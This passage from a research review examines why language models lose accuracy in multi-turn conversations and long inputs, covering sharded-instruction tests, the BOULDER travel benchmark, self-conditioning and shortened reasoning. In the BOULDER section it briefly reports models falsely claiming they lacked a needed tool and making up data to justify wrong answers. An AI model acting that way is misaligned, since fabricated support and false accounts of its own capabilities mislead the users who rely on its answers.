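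A separate experiment lowered the temperature, with 20 runs of each of 40 instructions. When GPT-4o received the full instruction in one message, its unreliability fell from 17.8 at temperature 1 to 2.8 at temperature 0. In Sharded conversations, setting both the model and the simulated user to temperature 0 lowered unreliability from 41.0 to 29.7 for GPT-4o and from 49.8 to 30.5 for GPT-4o mini. That still leaves much more variation than in the single-message version. Small numerical differences in the hardware can change a token even at temperature 0, and one changed token in an early reply can alter the user's next message and the rest of the conversation.

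### Newer models and other questions

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss was 33%, down from 39% in the original test, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python task, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, published in February 2026. The improvement may be smaller than it looks because the article describes the new loss as relative to Concat, whereas the original 39% is relative to Full. Relative to Concat, the original loss was about 36% to 38%, depending on the averaging method.

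Liu, Zhu and colleagues also found losses in newer models in their rerun with logically ordered shards. GPT-5.2's average fell to 48.5% from a reported 92.7% with the full instruction, although the four task scores behind the higher figure average 91.1%. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. The researchers attribute the loss to a mismatch between what users mean and what models infer.

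Li, Li and colleagues scored only the last answer, which removes the advantage of several attempts. Their five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In 977 of 2,989 pairs of model and instruction, the model did clearly worse in Sharded than in Full, meaning that it failed a right-or-wrong task it had solved in one message or scored at least 0.10 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) on another type of task. The count leaves out pairs in which the model did better in Sharded, so it overstates the net loss.

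The loss was smaller on factual questions with short answers. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, sharded 750 multi-hop questions and tested ten models. Their shards had a fixed order, unlike the original ones, so a later message could refer to "that film". When the models answered from memory, their average F1 (word overlap with the right answer) fell 17%, from 23.0 in Full to 19.0 in Sharded.

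Handa and Azad also tested the models with software that searched for relevant documents at every turn. The loss was 11.7% when the search used all of the user's messages so far and 16.3% when it used only the latest one. A message such as "it came out in 1994" is a poor search query by itself, so some of the 16.3% loss comes from finding the wrong documents rather than from the model's reasoning. Repeating earlier information almost removed the loss for some search methods, but not in the original test.

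### Travel questions alone and inside a dialogue

*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, by Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, introduced BOULDER in March 2026. This benchmark uses prewritten conversations instead of a simulated user. It has eight tasks:

- the total price of train tickets for a group
- the total price of a hotel booking
- the last train that arrives before sunset
- the average time between trains
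- which restaurants are open during a given period
- the distance between a hotel and a restaurant
- whether one place lies north, south, east or west of another
- the shortest walking route between several places

Each problem appears in two forms. In the isolated form, the model receives the data and a direct question. In the dialogue form, the model acts as a travel assistant and can call tools, such as a train search. The input already contains the earlier messages, the tool calls and their results, and the user asks the question in the last message. Both forms contain the same data, and none of the tools computes the answer.

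The researchers generated 100 problems for each task and tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and three sizes of Qwen3. They always took the most likely next token, so each model answered each problem once. They scored most answers as right or wrong. For distances and time intervals, they gave higher scores for smaller errors, with half a point for an error of 500 metres or 5 minutes.

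Seven models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 on the isolated problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored just above 0.70, because it often tried to write a program instead of answering. Scores were much lower in the dialogues. They fell more for small models such as Mistral Small 24B, but the drop was also statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling models to answer in at most two sentences often lowered scores only slightly further.

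In one example, the prompt gives the time of sunset as 19:57, and the user wants the last train that arrives before then. When given the problem on its own, the model picks the right train, which leaves at 17:59. In the dialogue, it puts sunset at 21:20 and recommends a train that arrives at 21:27, after even that incorrect sunset time.

### Separating turns, role and tools

Kartáč, Lango and Dušek changed one feature at a time to find out what lowered the scores.

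| Change | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Spread the isolated problem over several turns | Lower |
| Merge the dialogue into a single user message | Higher |
| Give the isolated problem the assistant's role instructions | Lower for many models |
| Remove the tools from the dialogue | Often higher, but still below the isolated problem |
| Remove travel subjects that the problem doesn't need | Higher for some models, lower for others |
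| Tell the model in the dialogue to take more time if it needs to reason | Higher for some models, with a large gap remaining |

The first two changes provide the best evidence that the number of turns affects scores. Adding turns lowered scores even when the role and the tools were absent, and removing turns raised scores even when both were present. The evidence on role is less clear, since the paper reports a significant effect for most models in one place and for half of them in another. Removing the tools also removes their descriptions, which shortens the input. The researchers leave open whether models did better without the tools because they had one less job or because they had less text to process.

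Replies were much shorter in the dialogues, even without an instruction to be brief. Models often gave an answer before justifying it. Some replies contained claims that the model lacked the right tool, or requests for details it already had. Others relied on shortcuts, such as judging a direction from street names instead of the coordinates, or on data made up to support a wrong answer. Some reversed a rule, for example by charging the discount instead of the discounted price.

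The role instructions shortened replies to the isolated problems, while the instruction to take more time didn't lengthen replies in the dialogues. Both results fit the idea that models calculate less carefully when they answer as an assistant. This may not apply to models that reason separately before replying, which the researchers left out because long reasoning would make an assistant too slow and expensive for live conversations.

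### What each design isolates

The tested model writes all its own replies in a Sharded conversation. It may guess before it has all the facts, and the guess stays in the input. The drop in accuracy from Concat to Sharded therefore combines the effects of having more turns, learning facts late and continuing from earlier guesses.

In BOULDER, the assistant's earlier replies come from templates, and the model has all the data it needs when the question arrives. The loss in accuracy therefore can't come from the model's own earlier mistakes. But the two main forms of the task differ in role, tools and amount of text as well as number of turns, so separating these effects requires BOULDER's extra tests.

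A seventh task in Laban and colleagues' study shows that spreading a task over several turns doesn't always lower accuracy. The user supplied two German sentences per turn, and the model translated everything it had received so far. GPT-4o's BLEU score was 35.9 when it received all ten sentences at once and 40.9 when it received them two at a time. GPT-4o mini's scores were 41.7 and 42.1. In a programming task, a new requirement can change the whole program, but new sentences barely affect the translation of earlier ones.

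This seems to conflict with BOULDER, where adding turns lowered scores even though no facts were missing, but the type of task may explain the difference. A model can translate two sentences without writing out any steps, but a short reply leaves it little room to add up the prices of four different tickets.

### What simulated and scripted users leave out

The simulated user in the sharding test has a narrow range of behaviour. Its prompt tells it to be lazy, give only brief statements and never ask questions. It doesn't give up, and it normally supplies every necessary fact by the end. *Found in Conversation* (2026) points out that its shards add information but never withdraw any. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) extends the test with users who propose a change and then accept or reject it.

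Laban and colleagues think that real conversations would cause larger losses, because people change their minds and misunderstand things. But people may also help the model more than the simulated user does. The researchers found that the simulated user rarely corrected a wrong reply and usually just moved on to the next shard. A person who asked about two kinds of pastry might object as soon as the model invented four. People also don't always split up their requests. In a study that Laban and colleagues cite, people who recreated complete instructions in a chat gave all the information 34% of the time. The 39% could therefore be too high or too low for real use.

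BOULDER's scripted user can't react to what a model says. If a model asks a sensible question, the conversation ends and the reply counts as a failure to answer. But every model receives the same history, so an easier conversation can't explain why one model scores higher than another. In the sharding test, each model's replies influence what the user reveals next, and two models can receive the same facts in different orders.

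## Why conversation history and long inputs derail reasoning

Restating the whole task at the end of a sharded conversation did not fully restore GPT-4o's accuracy, so something in the conversation seems to lower it. To find the cause, researchers remove or replace parts of the conversation and check whether accuracy returns. Most of these edits can't isolate a cause because they change several things at once.

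### Removing the model's own replies

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three models on 48 of Laban and colleagues' sharded school mathematics problems, each split across four to nine messages. In one version, the input at each turn contained the user's messages and the model's replies. The other version left out the model's replies. The model had to end every reply with a number or a statement that it needed more information. The table gives the models' success after the last message.

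| Model | With its own replies | Without them | Problems solved only without | Problems solved only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 89.6% | 12 | 2 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85.4% | 95.8% | 6 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.3% | 35.4% | 16 | 2 |

All three models did better without their earlier replies in the input, although the gain for Llama-4 Scout was not statistically significant. With its replies included, Mistral-7B tended to ask for more information even after the last message, when it had all the facts. Such requests made sense at earlier turns, so the model may have continued the pattern.

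Şenol describes the gain as the net effect of dropping the replies, because deleting them also shortens the input and moves the user's messages closer together. Li and colleagues controlled for length in a larger experiment on finished sharded conversations. They replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its last reply again. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 6.9 points with the single word and 6.8 points when they repeated the word to match the original reply's length. The shorter history therefore doesn't explain the gain. However, the lengths matched only approximately because they counted words, not tokens, and one word repeated many times is unusual text.

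The average gain was small, but there were large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 22.3 points on Actions, the task of writing commands for other software, and fell by 13.3 points on Code. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower on average without its earlier replies. On the right-or-wrong tasks, the edit turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Code scores may have fallen because models could no longer build on draft programs in their earlier replies, though Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. The average change on mathematics was small, whereas Şenol found gains of 10 to 29 points. The reason for the disagreement is unclear because the two experiments used different models and instructions, and Şenol deleted the replies rather than replacing them with a placeholder.

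Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone clearly worse than the single-message version. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement raised the score. This figure overstates how often a single reply causes the failure, because each conversation had about six replacements to try and repeated runs sometimes gave different results. The researchers therefore reran the later turns of 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, with and without the replacement. The average score was 8.5 points higher with it, so some replies do lower the score. A reply's distance from the final question made almost no difference.

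**In real chats, users often refer to what the assistant wrote**, as in "Can the opening be a bit more inviting?" In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to compare the replies four models wrote in 350 real conversations with and without the earlier assistant turns. Most of the models wrote somewhat worse replies when placeholders replaced those turns. When one-sentence summaries replaced them, three of the four models did about as well as with the full history, or better. The summaries also made the new replies shorter, because the models repeated less of their earlier text. On the sharded mathematics problems, omitting the earlier assistant replies recovered part of the loss, as Şenol also found.

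Huang and colleagues also searched for errors and habits that had spread from earlier replies, which they call context pollution. In one conversation, the user asked for code that used one clustering method and later for a version that used another, and the model carried over a setting that caused a bug in the new code. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge, found such carry-over in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. The researchers then replaced the assistant's turns with unrelated text of the same length and generated new replies. The carry-over disappeared in all 96 cases they retested.

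That result was almost certain in advance, because nothing can carry over from a reply that is no longer in the input. It shows that the content of the replies matters, but not that the new replies were correct. The researchers don't report rerunning the cases with the original history, which would show how many disappear by chance. The replacement text was not entirely neutral, since in one case GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text".

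### Planting errors in the history

Changing how many of the earlier replies are wrong alters the history less than deleting them, because its length and format stay the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of many common words. Each turn names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

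Even independent errors add up over a long task, as in the example of the swapped cups. If $p$ is the chance of getting one step right, the number of steps at which a model has an even chance of having made no mistake is

$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives 69 steps for $p = 0.99$ and 693 for $p = 0.999$. But the models' accuracy on single turns also fell as the conversation went on, which independent errors at a constant rate can't explain.

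Sinha and colleagues therefore wrote the model's earlier answers themselves and controlled what share were wrong. With no errors in the history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfect at turn 100, while smaller models had lost accuracy from length alone. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in the largest models. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

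This is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. The effect did not appear in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct results may make a model less likely to continue a pattern, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh on each turn. In models that don't reason first, removing earlier turns reduced the effect, but telling the models to check their answers did not eliminate it.

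On sharded tasks, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as other models, so reasoning does not protect models there in the same way. Their earlier replies in these tasks contain wrong assumptions about the task as well as wrong results. A model can correct a sum by recomputing it from the list, but to correct an assumption it has to notice that it guessed something the user never said.

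### Replacing the history with a correct summary

Şenol's second experiment used conversations of 100 turns. In each turn, the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse or an expense, and asked a question about the current state. A program computed the right answer. Before the test, Şenol set the difficulty separately for each model so that the questions were neither too easy nor too hard. One version of the input contained the full history, and the other contained only the new message and a summary of the current state. The program wrote the summary, so it was always correct.

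| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Over all 100 turns, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher with the summary than with the full history. Harder questions can't explain the drop, because even in conversations with easy questions throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary.

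The summary raises accuracy, but it changes at least three things at once. By turn 100, it shortens the input from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. It removes the model's earlier replies, including the wrong ones. It also does part of the task, because the model no longer has to work out a warehouse's stock from dozens of deliveries and transfers. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, and Şenol says the experiment doesn't separate them.

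Keeping only the user's messages would measure the effect of the model's replies, as in the first experiment. Adding the correct summary to the end of the full history would show how much the model gains from not having to work out the state itself. If accuracy were still lower than with the summary alone, the rest of the history would itself be reducing accuracy.

The three models are also much less capable than current ones. Even the hardest questions were too easy to test a newer open model, Gemma 4 31B, so the figures don't predict how the best models would do.

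**Resampling replies gave little warning that accuracy had collapsed.** Şenol sampled GPT-4o-mini's reply to each message three times with the same history. Between the first five turns and the last twenty, accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, but agreement between the answers fell only from 79% to 64%. The model often repeated the same wrong answer. Scores varied widely between runs in the sharding test, but each of those runs produced its own history. Someone who tests a model by resampling only the last reply could therefore mistake a consistent error for a reliable answer.

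### Guessing what the user means

Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that models fail on sharded tasks because they misread what the user wants, not because they can't do the task. They split the probability of a reply into two parts:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

Here $C$ is the conversation so far, $R$ is a reply, and $I$ is an intent, meaning a specific task the user may have in mind. $P(I \mid C)$ is the probability that the model interprets the conversation as a request for that task, and $P(R \mid I)$ is the probability that it then gives this reply. Suppose a model interprets the task correctly 60% of the time and, when it does, solves it 95% of the time. If a misinterpreted task never leads to the right answer, the model is right 57% of the time.

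On this account, nearly all of the loss comes from the first part, and the second barely changes in conversation. When a request is vague, the model assumes the user means what an average user would mean. It then confidently answers the wrong question and takes the next fragment of the user's request as agreement.

The formula holds only if the conversation stops affecting the model's answer once the model has settled on a task. Self-conditioning is evidence against this, because errors in the history lower accuracy even though the task is clear at every turn. Du and colleagues' finding that adding filler to fully stated problems lowers accuracy is also evidence against it.

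To test their account, Liu and colleagues put a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant answers. A third model wrote rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with single-message versions that had succeeded, using five problems from each task. The table gives average scores on the four tasks graded as right or wrong.

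| Model | Full instruction | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered between 55% and 62% of the loss. With GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation raised the score only to 54.7, and Mem0, a system that stores and looks up facts from a chat, raised it to 56.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has to identify how the user wants the facts applied, as well as recall them.

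But besides interpreting the user, the mediator merges scattered messages into one and withholds the earlier replies from the assistant. One of its published rules is to use only what the user provided and ignore the AI's responses. The mediator's largest gains, 40 to 46 points, were on Actions, the task on which Li and colleagues gained most by blanking out the replies.

Interpretation may not be necessary. In the original sharding test, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 on the same four tasks when it received all the shards as a plain, uninterpreted list in one message. That is about 10 points more than it scored with the mediator. The two scores come from different experiments, so a firm conclusion would require testing the list and the mediator in the same experiment.

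**Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models and better training can't close the gap.** They argue that if the user has left out a requirement, a larger model only becomes better at guessing what most people want. This is true early in a sharded conversation, when no model can work out how fast Jay's snowballs melt because the user hasn't yet mentioned that they melt.

The argument fails at the last turn, when the user has normally revealed every shard. The mediator's success is also evidence against it, since the mediator is a language model that recovers much of the task from the same conversation using a few general rules. Another model could learn such rules in training, or learn to wait for missing facts instead of guessing.

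As evidence, the researchers point out that the scores of models of very different ability fell by nearly the same proportion in the original test, which they put at about 60%. That figure appears to be the share of the score the models kept, since the average loss was 39%. Similar losses among models of one period don't establish a limit for later ones. When Li and colleagues ran newer models on the same instructions, the loss ranged from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest on full instructions but did not have the smallest loss, which shows that greater ability doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, not that scaling can't help.

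### Shorter reasoning in longer inputs

Added text can also change how long a model works on a problem. In *Reasoning Shift*, five models attempted 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with each problem presented once alone and once after 64,000 tokens from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after the plays | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after the plays | Change in reasoning |
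|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 | -51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 | -43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 | -32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 | -21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 | -14% |

The models that shortened their reasoning more also lost more accuracy, without exception. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, adding a few hundred tokens to the input shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer inputs shortened it by 50%. On a subset of 30 olympiad problems, each attempted 50 times, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-120B lost accuracy mainly on the medium and hard ones.

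The reasoning shrank mostly after the model had found an answer. In Qwen3-32B's reasoning on MATH-500, the part before the first candidate answer shrank by 12.4% and the part after it by 36.1%. To test whether the added text caused this, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning, removed its last 64 tokens, and let the model continue with different amounts of Shakespeare in the input. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens of it, and 46% with 16,000. It also wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often.

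Since the reasoning up to that point was identical, the added text must have made the model stop earlier. It may do so by making the model more confident. The researchers showed Qwen3-32B unfinished reasoning that it had written without added text and asked how sure it was of that reasoning. It chose the highest rating in 62.0% of cases without the plays and in 90.4% with 16,000 tokens of them.

**It is much less certain that shorter reasoning causes the wrong answers.** The researchers appended "Wait, let's check everything again" to reasoning that models had written with the plays in the input. When the plays stayed in the input, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. When they were removed, it rose to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them, well below the 74.5% it scored on the problems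 alone. With 400 problems, differences of about a point could be due to chance. Still, Gemma's results suggest that the plays make checking less effective as well as less frequent.

A training experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt that shorter reasoning causes the loss of accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on examples that included irrelevant text. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation came before a MATH-500 problem, the original model's reasoning shrank to 60% of its usual length and the retrained model's to 91%. But the retrained model still lost 6.3 points of accuracy, compared with 5.4 for the original. After 32,000 tokens of the plays, the retrained model lost 2.3 points and the original lost 3.1. Retraining therefore restored most of the length but not the accuracy, though the model may have learned to write more without checking its work any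 better.

Models can also reason much less with little loss of accuracy. On graduate-level science questions that followed an unrelated exchange, Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 74% fewer reasoning tokens, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. Some of the reasoning that models skip is probably unnecessary, at least on questions they find easy.

### Copying evidence after reasoning

More reasoning can create a different problem if the model must then retrieve something from the input. *RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) tested this by giving models a long table of keys and values. In the direct task, the question names a key and the model returns its value. In the other task, the model must first solve a mathematics problem whose answer is the key. The results table shows average accuracy for inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

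| Model | Direct lookup | Lookup after mathematics | After mathematics, with the key supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 27.1% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 33.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, without thinking | 82.2% | 47.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with thinking | 72.9% | 53.4% | 52.5% |

For the last column, the researchers chose cases in which the model had solved the mathematics problem correctly. They stopped it just before the lookup, supplied the right key and the exact start of its entry, and let it continue. The model then only had to copy the value, but it often invented one instead. In one example, Qwen3-8B found the correct key, 2880, and listed more than 250 keys from memory before giving a value that did not belong to 2880. It gave the same wrong value when the researchers supplied the key and the start of the entry.

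Wrong arithmetic or a forgotten key therefore can't explain most of the loss. Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that the text a model writes while reasoning distracts it when it tries to copy, but this is only a hypothesis. The two tasks also differ in their questions and instructions, and the experiment has no version with neutral text of the same length between the question and the lookup. The amount of extra text seems too small to matter by itself. On inputs of thousands of tokens, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off wrote an average of only 236 more tokens in the mathematics version, yet its accuracy fell by almost 35 points.

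The researchers also trained models to mark when they need something from the input. The software then allows only tokens that continue a passage from the input, until the model ends the quotation. The model therefore can't invent a value, although it can still copy the wrong passage. For a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on lookup after mathematics rose from 23.0% to 97.6% in short inputs and from 7.5% to 86.3% in long ones. Averaged over all lengths, accuracy on this task was 92.8% with the restriction and 72.1% with the same training but no restriction. Forced copying therefore accounts for part of the gain, but that doesn't explain why unrestricted copying fails after reasoning.

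Du and colleagues' remedy is to have the model recite the evidence before it starts to solve the problem. This would avoid the difficulty when the necessary evidence can be identified in advance. In the mathematics version of the lookup task it can't, because the model has to reason first to determine which entry to copy.
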